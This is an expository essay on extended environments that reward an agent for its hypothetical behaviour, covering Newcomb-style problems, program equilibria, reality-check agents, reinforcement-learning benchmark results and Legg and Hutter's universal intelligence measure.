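*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) argues that two standard theories of rational choice do badly in this problem. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, and evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Once the agent has seen that box B is full, taking both boxes yields \$1,001,000 and taking B alone yields \$1,000,000, so each theory recommends taking both. An agent that follows either theory therefore finds box B empty. The paper proposes a third theory, which compares the possible outputs of the agent's decision function, including their effect on the prediction, and recommends taking B alone.

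### Impossible histories

The third agent never sees a full box, but an ordinary environment could show it one. Other histories can't occur in any environment because they contain an action the agent would not have taken.

Alexander and colleagues call a history $x_1y_1\dots x_n$ *possible* for $\pi$ if $\pi(x_1y_1\dots x_i)=y_i$ for every $i<n$, and *impossible* otherwise. This condition applies only to the agent's own past actions, so a history with a single percept and no actions is possible for every agent.

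As we saw, specifying an agent's first three moves takes 42 entries, one for each history, when there are two actions and two possible percepts. For each sequence of percepts, only one sequence of past actions agrees with the agent's choices, so 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 of the histories can each be reached in some ordinary environment, and the other 28 can't be reached in any.

Two agents $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are *traditionally equivalent* if $\pi_1(s)=\pi_2(s)$ for every history $s$ that is possible for $\pi_1$. The definition covers only histories possible for $\pi_1$, but the relation is symmetric. If it were not, there would be a shortest history $s$ that is possible for $\pi_2$ and on which the agents differ. They agree on all the shorter histories that $s$ passes through, so $\pi_1$ would have taken the same actions as in $s$. Then $s$ is possible for $\pi_1$, so the agents must agree on it, which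 is a contradiction.

Two agents are traditionally equivalent exactly when they behave identically in every ordinary deterministic environment. Every history that arises in such an environment is possible for the agent that produced it, so by induction two equivalent agents generate the same sequence. Conversely, if two agents differ on a history that is possible for one of them, they behave differently in an environment that sends that history's percepts in order regardless of the agent's actions. Each of Russell and Subramanian's agent functions, which take only percepts as input, therefore represents a whole class of traditionally equivalent agents.

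Extended environments can separate agents within such a class. Alexander and colleagues prove this with two actions $a$ and $b$, one fixed observation $o$, and the history

$$s=(0,o)\;b\;(0,o),$$

in which the agent has played $b$ after a first percept with reward 0. The environment starts by computing $\pi(s)$. If the answer is $a$, the first percept has reward 1, and otherwise it has reward 0. All later rewards are 0.

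Let $\pi_1$ always play $a$. Let $\pi_2$ play $b$ on $s$ and $a$ on every other history. Both agents would play $a$ after a first percept of $(0,o)$, so $s$ is impossible for both. Since they agree on every other history, they are traditionally equivalent. But $\pi_1(s)=a$ and $\pi_2(s)=b$, so the value of $\pi_1$ is 1 and the value of $\pi_2$ is 0, even though both agents play $a$ forever. The environment is well-behaved, since any agent's total reward in it is either 0 or 1.

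The question of what an agent would do after an action it would never take has an answer, even though it may sound incoherent. The agent $\pi$ is a function on all histories, including the history $s$ in which it took that action, so the answer is whatever $\pi$ returns on $s$. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) discusses a different question that does involve a contradiction. If a deterministic decision function $f$ returns $b$ on input $x$, an agent weighing its other options has to consider what would happen if $f(x)$ were $c$, which contradicts the fact that $f(x) = b$.

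The answer may still tell us little about the agent, since a designer could fill in the entries for impossible histories arbitrarily without affecting performance in any ordinary environment. The distinction between possible and impossible histories also depends on determinism. If we call a history possible for a random agent when each of its past actions had positive probability, then an agent that gives every action positive probability at every step has no impossible histories.

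### The agent or its program

An ordinary environment responds to the actions taken, while an extended one may respond to the whole function $\pi$. A third kind responds to the program that computes $\pi$, so it can treat two programs differently even if they return the same action on every history.

The definition of a *computable* extended environment excludes this third kind. A computer can't receive an infinite function as input, so Alexander and colleagues give it a program for the agent instead. They call $\mu$ computable if there is a computable function $\hat\mu$ such that

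$$\hat\mu(\hat\pi,h)=\mu(\pi,h)$$

for every history $h$, every computable agent $\pi$ and every program $\hat\pi$ that computes $\pi$. So $\hat\mu$ receives code, but it has to return the same percept for all programs of one agent.

This condition is easy to break by accident. One of the test environments rewards an agent for acting as it would with half its learning rate, the number that controls how strongly new experience changes its behaviour. The environment's description assumes that one procedure can read the rate from the agent's program and another can change it. Suppose one program stores the rate 0.25 and uses it directly, while a second stores 0.5 and uses its square, which is also 0.25. If the rest of their code is the same, both compute the same agent. Halving the stored number gives an effective rate of 0.125 in the first program and 0.0625 in the second. The two altered programs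 may act differently, so the environment could reward one original program and punish the other for the same action.

### Each percept depends on finitely many answers

A theorem of computability theory implies that $\hat\mu$ can learn no more from an agent's program than it could by running the agent on finitely many histories, even though the program describes the agent completely. According to *Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* (2021), Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield proved the theorem in 1957, and Ceitin independently proved a more general version in 1962. The theorem covers procedures that take a program for a total computable function, meaning one that always returns a value, and give the same result for every program of that function. Each result then depends on only finitely many of the function's values. *On the information carried by programs about the objects they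 compute* (2014) concludes that a machine with a program for such a function can decide no more about it than a machine that can only look up its values.

Alexander and colleagues don't mention this theorem, but we can apply it to their definition. If we fix a history $h$ and number the histories that end in a percept, a computable agent becomes a total computable function from numbers to actions, and $\hat\mu$ is a procedure of the kind the theorem covers. The theorem is about functions that may return any number, while an agent returns one of finitely many actions, so we convert every other output into an action. *Computability of simple games* (2007) uses a similar conversion when it applies the theorem to voting games. Then for every computable agent $\pi$ there is a finite list of histories such that every computable agent that agrees with $\pi$ on the list receives the same percept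 as $\pi$ after $h$.

The proof uses a program $Q$ that has access to its own code, which the recursion theorem allows. Let $x$ be the percept that $\pi$ receives after $h$. Given the history numbered $n$, $Q$ first runs $\hat\mu$ for $n$ steps on $Q$'s own code and $h$.

- If that run has not returned $x$, then $Q$ answers as $\pi$ would.
- If it returned $x$ at some step $t\leq n$, then $Q$ searches for an agent $\rho$ that agrees with $\pi$ on all histories numbered below $t$, plays one fixed action on all but finitely many histories, and receives a percept other than $x$ after $h$. It then answers as $\rho$ would.

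Such agents are simple enough for $Q$ to list and test one by one.

If the run never returned $x$, then $Q$ would compute $\pi$, and $\hat\mu$ would have to return $x$, a contradiction. So the run returns $x$ at some step $t$. If some simple agent $\rho$ agreed with $\pi$ below $t$ but did not receive $x$, then $Q$ would find such a $\rho$ and compute it, and $\hat\mu$ would have to return the percept for $\rho$, which is not $x$. This contradicts the run returning $x$, so every simple agent that agrees with $\pi$ below $t$ receives $x$.

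Any other computable agent $\sigma$ that agrees with $\pi$ below $t$ also receives the same percept as $\pi$. If $\sigma$ received a different percept, the argument applied to $\sigma$ would give a number $t'$ such that all simple agents that agree with $\sigma$ below $t'$ receive that different percept. A simple agent that agrees with $\sigma$ below both $t$ and $t'$ would receive two different percepts after the same history, which is impossible.

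Some extended environments are not computable. One example gives a first reward of 1 if the agent never plays $b$ on any history, and 0 otherwise. No program can compute this reward from a finite list of the agent's answers, because any such list from an agent that always plays $a$ could also come from an agent that plays $b$ on some other history.

The limit applies to each percept separately. An environment can use new answers at every turn, so an agent's value may depend on infinitely many of them. The theorem also sets no single bound on the length of the lists for all agents, and it assumes that the agent always returns an action. For functions that may fail to return a value, *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) gives a related result by Myhill and Shepherdson. But finite dependence is not a general law of computation. *Some results related to the continuity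 problem* (2016) cites a counterexample by Friedberg for other kinds of objects.

### When the source code matters

Game theorists have studied agents that read each other's code since the 1980s. Their usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1.

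*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version of a game in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code and returns an action. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this concept in 2004.

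Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, but there is also a cooperative one. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits the same idea to earlier work by Howard and by McAfee. CliqueBot can obtain its own code in the same way as $Q$ above. Programs that reproduce their own source are called quines. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) usually assumes instead that each program has access to its code.

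This form of cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. But if the altered copy compares its opponent with its own new text, it also computes a different function, because it cooperates with a different program. A program that contains CliqueBot's original text and cooperates with exactly that text has different code from CliqueBot but returns the same action on every input. Against CliqueBot, a true copy gets 2 and this program gets 0, so the difference comes only from their code. As an environment, CliqueBot therefore breaks the condition that all programs of one agent receive the same percepts.

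Barasz and colleagues make cooperation less dependent on how the programs are written, using a program called FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove in Peano Arithmetic, a standard formal theory of the natural numbers, that the other program cooperates with it. Take two FairBots written differently. Let $A$ be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. If $A$ is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so $B$ is true. Likewise, if $B$ is provable, $A$ is true. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove that if "$A$ and $B$" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, if Peano Arithmetic can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can also prove the statement. So $A$ and $B$ are both provable, and the two programs cooperate.

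A program that must halt can only check proofs up to some length $k$. Duclaux and colleagues describe such a program, DupocBot, and cite a proof that two copies of it cooperate when $k$ is large enough. The result of the search still depends partly on the other program's code, because there are finitely many proofs of at most $k$ characters but infinitely many programs that compute any one function. If each proof is about one particular program, a bounded search must fail for all but finitely many of the programs that compute a given cooperative function.

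Simulation avoids this because it uses only the opponent's behaviour, however either program is written. Two programs that always simulate the opponent and copy its action would simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a variant that cooperates with a small probability $\varepsilon$ without simulating, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends with probability 1, after $1/\varepsilon$ program runs on average (20 if $\varepsilon=0.05$). The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate.

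Some models in formal decision theory also depend on the agent's policy but not on its code. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) models the policies of other parties as functions of the agent's policy. One such function returns the agent's own policy, which in effect makes the other party a copy. The formalism doesn't distinguish an exact copy from a different agent that acts the same way in all relevant situations.

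### Are these problems fair?

In the transparent problem, an agent that takes both boxes gets \$1,000 because of what kind of agent it is, and some philosophers consider this unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Gibbard and Harper (1978) and Lewis (1981) argued that problems like Newcomb's punish rational behaviour. On this view, taking both boxes is rational because the choice can't change what is in them, and the predictor merely rewards people disposed to choose irrationally. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that unfair problems are easy to invent. For example, a predictor could pay only agents that always choose the alphabetically first action, and this would not be evidence in favour of choosing alphabetically.

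They reply that Newcomb's predictor is different because it responds only to an agent's decision, not to how the agent reaches it. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. An agent can get the million by predictably taking one box, whatever leads it to do so.

By this standard, a game against CliqueBot is unfair, since the outcome depends on the text of a program as well as on its behaviour. But an environment can be unfair even if its outcome depends only on the agent's function. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it would be unfair to pay \$1,000,000 only to agents who would take both boxes in a separate Newcomb's problem. An extended environment can do this by simulating the agent on a history from the other problem. The environment that separates $\pi_1$ from $\pi_2$ is also hard to defend as fair,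 because the reward depends on what the agent would do in a situation that no environment could put it in. Alexander and colleagues include such cases on purpose because they want to score agents over the whole class of extended environments.

Ordinary environments can single out an agent too. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a game that punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of one particular agent. That agent always loses, although the outcome depends only on the action taken. They regard the game as unfair and admit they have no general way to turn it into an equivalent game aimed at a different agent. This example shows that their informal definition of fairness needs more work.

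For Newcomb's problem itself, I think their reply succeeds against the charge that the predictor targets a particular way of reasoning.

The prediction tracks the choice, so any method of choosing that leads to one box earns the million. This reply does not settle which choice is rational, since both sides accept every payoff in the table. The ranking by value compares whole functions, and those that take B alone when it is full have higher value. A defender of two-boxing can accept that ranking and still favor taking both boxes, because their question is about a single choice with the contents of the boxes held fixed, where taking both always pays \$1,000 more.

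## Tests with environments that reward hypothetical behaviour

Alexander and colleagues wrote a library of extended environments and ran several ordinary learning algorithms in them to see how well they perform. Four of the environments show what kinds of behaviour a rule can reward when it has access to the agent. Each of the four gives a reward of 1 or −1 after every action, so total rewards don't converge and none of these environments is well-behaved. Discounting would fix this, but the experiments use averages instead.

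### Acting as if all rewards had been zero

The first environment has only one observation, $O$, and its first percept is $(0,O)$. For any percept $x$, let $x'$ be the same percept with its reward replaced by 0. Then

$$\mu(\pi,x_1y_1\dots x_ny_n)=\begin{cases}(1,O) & \text{if } y_n=\pi(x_1'y_1\dots x_n'),\\ (-1,O) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent gets a reward of 1 if it would have taken the same action after the same history with every reward set to 0. The past actions in that history stay the same.

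Consider again the agent that plays A first, repeats its latest action after a reward of 1, and otherwise switches.

| Turn | Latest reward | Action | Action if all rewards were 0 | Next reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | A | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | A | B | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | B | B | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | B | A | −1 |

On turn 5 the agent switches back to A and the cycle starts over. After each reward of 1, the agent repeats an action that it would have dropped after a 0. It gets −1 for this, so its average reward is 0. An agent that always plays A gets 1 every turn.

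Alexander and colleagues describe the environment as seemingly paradoxical, because an agent could work out the rule and then ignore rewards only because it gets rewarded for doing so. The formula still gives such an agent a definite score, because it compares the agent's action with the one it would take after a history in which every reward was zero. In that history, ignoring rewards has never earned a reward. If the agent would act differently there, it gets −1.

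In the first version of the paper, from October 2021, Alexander and colleagues list two other readings of "ignoring rewards" that they programmed. One counts only positive rewards as rewards. The other compares the agent's $n$-th action with the $n$-th action it would take in an environment that always gives 0, so the past actions can differ too.

### The tempting button

On each turn of the second environment, the agent sees a button with probability ¼. If there is a button, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. If there is no button, the agent's action has no effect. Instead, the environment computes what the agent would do if its latest observation had been a button, and gives −1 if it would push and 1 if it would not.

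Let $p$ be the probability that the agent pushes, or would push, if the current turn has a button. Its expected reward for the turn is

$$\tfrac14\bigl(p-(1-p)\bigr)+\tfrac34\bigl((1-p)-p\bigr)=\tfrac12-p.$$

Always pushing gives 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and never pushing gives −0.25 + 0.75 = +0.5. The best policy is therefore never to push, even though pushing a button that is actually there gives a reward of 1 and doesn't reduce later rewards.

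Alexander and colleagues tested four learning algorithms. Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action under each observation, and DQN replaces the table with a neural network. A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They ran each algorithm five times with different random seeds, for 100,000 steps each time. The last column of the table below is $p=\frac12-r$, where $r$ is the average reward.

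| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Implied rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | 99.8% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

The standard errors are all below 0.01. An agent that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to push would average 0, so all four did worse than chance.

Q-learning shows most clearly what goes wrong. After each step, it moves one estimate towards the reward it just received plus a discounted estimate of what will follow. When there is a button, pushing gives 1 and not pushing gives −1, and the next observation is random either way, so the estimate for pushing ends up about 2 higher than the estimate for not pushing. When there is no button, all actions get the same reward, so their estimates end up about equal. The penalty for pushing lowers the estimates for turns without a button, but it doesn't lower the estimate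 for pushing relative to the estimate for not pushing.

Leaving a button alone now and then doesn't show the learner how much reward it loses by pushing, either. Doing so once gives it −1 immediately and barely changes its policy, so it still gets −1 on most turns without a button. With the agent held fixed, the environment is an ordinary one in which pushing is better. The learner solves that environment correctly, but each step towards pushing also replaces it with a worse one.

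A preference for pushing, combined with random exploration, explains nearly all of Q-learning's score. Alexander and colleagues give its exploration setting as 0.9. If that is the chance of taking the action with the highest estimate, and otherwise the learner picks one of two actions at random, then a learner that prefers pushing pushes 95 percent of the time and scores −0.45. PPO may have scored better simply because it had learned less by the end, and probably not because it had learned anything about the rule. In a wider set of tests with the same number of steps, PPO with its default settings scored far below the other three.

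The same kind of algorithm can do well when the reward for a policy comes with the action. The 2021 version of the paper includes a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the second box is opaque and a copy of the agent is the predictor. Standard agents quickly learned to take only the opaque box. They got \$1,000,000 whenever they took it alone and \$1,000 whenever they took both, so their estimates for the two actions reflected the prediction. In the tempting button environment, by contrast, the agent loses reward on turns when there is no button to push.

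### Acting as if history were reversed

The third environment again has one observation and starts with $(0,O)$. After that, the agent gets 1 if

$$y_n=\pi(x_ny_{n-1}x_{n-1}\dots y_1x_1)$$

and −1 otherwise. A history that starts and ends with a percept still does so when reversed, so the agent always has an answer.

An agent that chooses each action from its latest percept alone gets a reward of 1 whenever it repeats its first action, because the reversed history always ends in $x_1$ and so the hypothetical action is always that first action. The incentive is much harder to describe for an agent that takes its whole history into account. Alexander and colleagues accept that people might never do well in this environment. They imagine training a person to speak backwards. The person might learn to imitate backward speech, but would still act as if time were moving forwards and would hear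 their own speech backwards.

### Acting as if the learning rate were halved

The fourth environment uses two procedures. One, $\ell$, reads the learning rate from an agent's program, and the other, $f$, changes it. The agent gets 1 if

$$y_n=f\bigl(\pi,\ell(\pi)/2\bigr)(x_1y_1\dots x_n)$$

and −1 otherwise.

Suppose a learner's estimate is 1 for A and 0.2 for B. It plays A and gets −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for A moves halfway to −1 and becomes 0, so the learner switches to B. With a rate of 0.25, the estimate falls to 0.5 and the learner stays with A. If both versions started with the same estimates, the environment rewards the learner with the 0.5 rate for playing A, even though its estimates now favour B.

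This rule depends on the code, not only on the function that the code computes. Any computable agent can get a perfect score with a suitable program. The programmer hard-codes the rate that the program uses, and puts an unused number where $\ell$ looks for the rate. The program with the unused number halved always takes the same action as the original, so the agent gets 1 every turn.

The rule would count as an extended environment in the strict sense only if the procedures $\ell$ and $f$ ignored such differences between programs. In 2021, Alexander and colleagues wrote that this environment requires a more practical framework than their formal definition. The later version presents it with a formula like the others but deliberately leaves $\ell$ and $f$ vague. Another environment from the 2021 library clearly depends on the agent's code, because it rewards agents for responding quickly and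 uses Python's debugger to count the steps the agent's program takes.

### Training and querying copies

To find out what an agent would do after a different history, a program has to train a copy of the agent on that history, because training the agent itself would change its later behaviour. Alexander and colleagues therefore give the environment a *class*, which is code for making any number of untrained copies of the agent. The environment with zeroed rewards runs as follows.

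1. At the start, the environment makes one copy of the agent.
2. When the agent acts, the environment queries the copy for its action and compares the two.
3. The environment trains the copy on the agent's actual action with a reward of 0. The main program trains the agent on the same step with the real reward.

The copy's training is therefore always the same as the agent's except for the rewards. Each turn adds only one step to that training, which makes long runs practical.

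This shortcut doesn't work for reversed history. The newest turn belongs at the beginning of the reversed history, but the existing copy has already learned from the turns that should come after it. What an agent learns can depend on the order of its training, so the environment has to make a new copy every turn and train it on the whole history. Over 100,000 turns, this takes about 5 billion training steps, compared with 100,000 for a copy that learns as it goes. Alexander and colleagues could run 23 of the 25 environments in the original collection efficiently. The two exceptions were reversed history and an environment based on déjà vu, which inserts new turns in the middle of the history.

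A copy is informative only if it acts as the agent would. Alexander and colleagues call a class *semi-deterministic* if any two copies made during the same run of a program, and trained identically, act identically. Suppose an agent ignores its rewards and tosses a fair coin for each action. If the copy tosses its own coin, their actions match only half the time, so the agent averages 0 in the first environment even though it ignores rewards. If both read the same list of random numbers, prepared in advance, their actions always match and the agent gets 1 every turn. This requirement is weaker than determinism because the list can change between runs.

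Copies also must not affect one another. If an agent stores what it learns in a file that all copies share, training a copy changes the real agent, and the environment no longer measures what it should.

### The reality check

Some of these environments query the agent about impossible histories, which contain an action that the agent would not have taken. Alexander and colleagues propose a transformation, the *reality check*, that changes an agent's behaviour only on such histories. For a deterministic agent $\pi$ and a history $h=x_1y_1\dots x_n$, it is

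$$\pi_{\mathrm{RC}}(h)=\begin{cases}\pi(h) & \text{if } h \text{ is possible for } \pi_{\mathrm{RC}},\\ \pi(x_1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Once a history contains an action that $\pi_{\mathrm{RC}}$ would not have taken, the agent keeps repeating its first response. Alexander and colleagues compare the agent to someone who wonders how they got here and suspects they are dreaming.

The definition refers to $\pi_{\mathrm{RC}}$ on both sides, but the first case requires only its values on shorter histories. We can also replace "possible for $\pi_{\mathrm{RC}}$" with "possible for $\pi$". Suppose the two agents agree on every history possible for $\pi$ that is shorter than $h$.

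- If $h$ is possible for $\pi$, then so is every earlier stage of $h$ that ends in a percept. The agents agree at those stages, so $\pi_{\mathrm{RC}}$ would also have taken the actions in $h$, and $h$ is possible for $\pi_{\mathrm{RC}}$.
- If $h$ is impossible for $\pi$, take the first action in $h$ that $\pi$ would not have taken. The history just before that action is possible for $\pi$, so the agents agree on it, and $\pi_{\mathrm{RC}}$ would not have taken the action either. Then $h$ is impossible for both.

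In the first case $\pi_{\mathrm{RC}}(h)=\pi(h)$, so the agents also agree on $h$ and the induction continues. The reality check is therefore traditionally equivalent to the original agent.

Since traditionally equivalent agents behave identically in every ordinary deterministic environment, the reality check changes nothing there.

An extended environment may send different percepts to the two agents. Even then, $\pi_{\mathrm{RC}}$ follows $\pi$'s rule and never freezes on the histories it actually encounters, because its past actions are always the ones it would have taken.

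### Why freezing can help

Here is the reality check of the earlier example agent in the environment with zeroed rewards.

| Turn | Latest reward | Action | Action if all rewards were 0 | Next reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | A | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | A | B | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | B | A (frozen) | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | A | A (frozen) | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | A | A (frozen) | 1 |

On turn 2 the agent plays A, although it would have played B if all rewards had been 0. From turn 3 onwards, the zeroed history contains an action that the agent would not have taken, so the hypothetical action is always A. The agent soon settles on A and gets a reward of 1 every turn, while the original agent still averages 0.

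The same thing happens with any deterministic agent. As long as its actions match its hypothetical ones, it gets a reward of 1. The first mismatch gives it −1 and makes every later zeroed history impossible. After that, the environment rewards the agent's first action and punishes all others, a rule Q-learning can learn easily. Alexander and colleagues expect a similar benefit with reversed history and the halved learning rate, since both can also lead to impossible histories.

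However, the reality check has no effect with the tempting button. The environment changes only the latest observation, and whether a history is possible depends only on the actions taken before that observation. So the changed history is still possible, and a deterministic agent and its reality check both give the answer $\pi(h)$. The reality check also has no effect in the version of the first environment that compares the agent with its behaviour in an all-zero environment, because the agent itself produces the history in the all-zero environment.

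Alexander and colleagues call checking one's own past actions an inherently self-reflective process, which is a fair description of the check itself. But the reward improves because the agent's hypothetical behaviour becomes so simple that a learner no longer needs to know anything about it. In the example, the agent never finds out that the environment compares it with a copy. It learns to play A just as it would in an ordinary environment that rewards A.

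An environment could also make freezing harmful by simulating the agent on impossible histories and punishing it for repeating one action there. Alexander and colleagues consider such environments contrived and know of no natural-seeming ones in which the reality check would generally do worse than the original agent. The agents' universal scores depend partly on how much weight contrived environments receive.

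### Results on 25 environments

In October 2021 and January 2022, Alexander and colleagues reported tests on a set of 25 extended environments. They paired each environment with its *opposite*, in which every reward has the reverse sign, because very simple agents can otherwise score well by luck. An agent that always takes the same action gets 1 every turn in the environments with zeroed rewards and reversed history. It also gets the best score in the environment with the tempting button, as long as its fixed action isn't pushing the button. With the opposites included, its average is exactly 0.

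Each algorithm again ran for 100,000 steps per environment with five random seeds.

| Algorithm | Original | With reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |
| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 |

The first four improved, PPO by far the most. "Simple" takes the first action that has never led to a punishment after the current observation, or action 0 if there is no such action. It beat every standard algorithm, but the reality check lowered its score. Alexander and colleagues attribute its high score to the simplicity of the environments. They also warn against using these numbers to rank the other algorithms, since they tested only one combination of settings for each.

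Asking the agent about itself directly might be a better test of self-knowledge. One environment in the library shows the agent statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1" and rewards it for identifying which are true. We can't tell from the overall average how much of an algorithm's score came from environments like this one.

### The CartPole experiments

By July 2022, Alexander and colleagues considered their example environments far too simple to be good practical benchmarks, and combined two of them with CartPole. CartPole is a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and gets a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up.

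The combined environment works like a game with two joysticks that differ only in colour. On each turn the agent chooses a direction and a joystick. Only the direction affects the cart, and the extended environment uses only the choice of joystick. In one experiment, the agent should use the joystick it would have used if all past rewards had been 0, and in the other, the one it would have used with half its learning rate. If it picks the wrong joystick, its reward for that step drops from 1 to −1.

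They ran DQN, PPO and the reality checks of both for 10,000 CartPole episodes in each combined environment, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. They first had to make the algorithms semi-deterministic. The reality check also needs this, because the software compares each action in the training data with the action the agent would take. If the agent picked a new random action for the comparison, it could fail the check on its own real history and freeze.

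The reality check clearly improved both algorithms' performance in both environments. Alexander and colleagues plot the average reward per episode but give no table of final scores, so the size of the effect is hard to state.

The experiments cover one ordinary task, two algorithms and two extended environments. The reality check was already expected to help in both extended environments, and neither is like the tempting button, where it can't help. The results therefore support that specific prediction but provide little evidence about extended environments in general.

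The results also don't show that an agent needs self-knowledge to do well. An agent that always uses the same joystick never gets a penalty in either experiment, because it would have used that joystick with different rewards or a different learning rate too. It only has to learn to balance the pole in CartPole, whereas Alexander and colleagues say that mastering the combined game would apparently also take enough self-reflection to work out the penalties. The reality check pushes learners towards this solution, because once the copy freezes, it always picks the same joystick, and the agent only has to learn which one.

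A useful comparison would have been an ordinary DQN or PPO agent with its joystick choice fixed in advance. If it did as well as the reality check, the benefit would come from keeping the joystick choice constant. Another useful test would use a task that no constant choice solves, such as judging statements about the agent's own actions.

Alexander and colleagues published the paper in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in November 2022. No independent group seems to have replicated these experiments so far, even though the code is public and the original 25 environments ran on a laptop.

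### Pseudo-visible players in games

Alexander and Pedersen presented an application to computer games in 2022. In their design, computer-controlled characters can see a *pseudo-visible* player, but their training discourages them from reacting. They can still react when the stakes are high enough, which they couldn't do if the player were invisible.

The training environment draws each scene in two stages, first without the player and then with the player added. The character acts on the complete picture. If the player is pseudo-visible, the environment also queries the character's policy on the picture without the player, and subtracts a penalty $q$ from the reward if the two actions differ. This training happens before anyone plays the game, so nobody has to simulate a human player.

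The larger $q$ is, the more a character must stand to gain from reacting before it reacts. Suppose a guard receives a penalty of $q=5$ for reacting and would lose 100 if the player stole a treasure. Reacting is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 5 percentage points, so the guard may ignore the player until the player gets close. With $q=0$, the game is the same as without pseudo-visibility, provided that querying the policy doesn't change the policy.

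The rule compares actions on a single scene, which leaves loopholes. Alexander and Pedersen describe a racing driver who swerves all the time. Because the driver would also swerve if the player weren't there, the driver can cut the player off without a penalty. In another example, a soldier points at the player and other soldiers open fire. Only the soldier who points gets a penalty, because the others would still see their comrade pointing and fire at the same spot if the player were missing from the scene.

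They expect standard algorithms to have trouble learning when the penalty applies. The reality check wouldn't help a deterministic policy here, since the environment changes only the latest observation, as it does with the tempting button. They propose a different transformation, which adds a label to each observation. If the player is pseudo-visible, the label gives the action that the agent would take with the player erased. Otherwise it is a dummy value. The agent can then avoid the penalty by taking the action on the label.

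Alexander and Pedersen prove that running the transformed agent is equivalent to running the original algorithm in an environment that supplies the labels. They argue informally that this should make learning easier. If the labels were random actions and the agent were penalized for not following them, an original game that is an MDP would remain one, and an algorithm that does well on such problems should learn to follow the labels. Labels that come from the agent's own policy should be no harder to learn from. They did not test this experimentally.

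Labels of this kind would not be enough to solve the tempting button. Q-learning could learn that turns labelled "would push" give a reward of −1, but no action on those turns changes the reward. The agent can avoid the penalty only by not pushing when there is a button, and Q-learning still estimates that pushing then is worth about 2 more than not pushing. In the game, the penalty depends on the action taken on the same turn as the label, so the agent can use the label immediately.

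## Scoring an agent over all environments

An agent's value in one environment shows only how well the agent does there. To compare agents in general, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) combines an agent's values over infinitely many environments into one number. The environments can't all count equally, because infinitely many equal positive weights have an infinite sum. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, measuring simplicity by the length of a program.

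### Program length and weight

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings of that length have no program much shorter than themselves. Legg and Hutter number all the computable environments and define the complexity $K(\mu)$ of an environment $\mu$ as the complexity of its number, which is roughly the length of the shortest program for $\mu$.

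This length depends on the language of the program. The theory fixes a *universal machine*, a Turing machine that can run any program and simulate any other Turing machine. Choosing one is like choosing a programming language. No valid program on this machine may be the beginning of another. If we write a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, a given program of $n$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$, and no two programs can come up in the same series of tosses. The numbers $2^{-K(\mu)}$ therefore add up to at most 1, and Legg and Hutter use them as weights:

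$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^\pi_\mu.$$

The sum runs over all well-behaved environments, so the score, like the values, lies between −1 and 1. (In Legg and Hutter's original version, rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1.)

Suppose there were only three environments, with the made-up program lengths below. Each gives a single reward of 1 if the agent meets its condition, and only rewards of 0 if it doesn't.

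| Condition for the reward | Length in bits | Weight | Value of A, A, A, A, … | Value of B, A, B, A, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action is A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Second action differs from the first | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
| First four actions are B, A, B, A | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 1 |

The agent that always plays A scores 0.25. The alternating agent scores 0.125 + 0.03125 = 0.15625, although it succeeds in two environments out of three. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so success in complicated environments adds little. Legg and Hutter conclude that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can only play chess.

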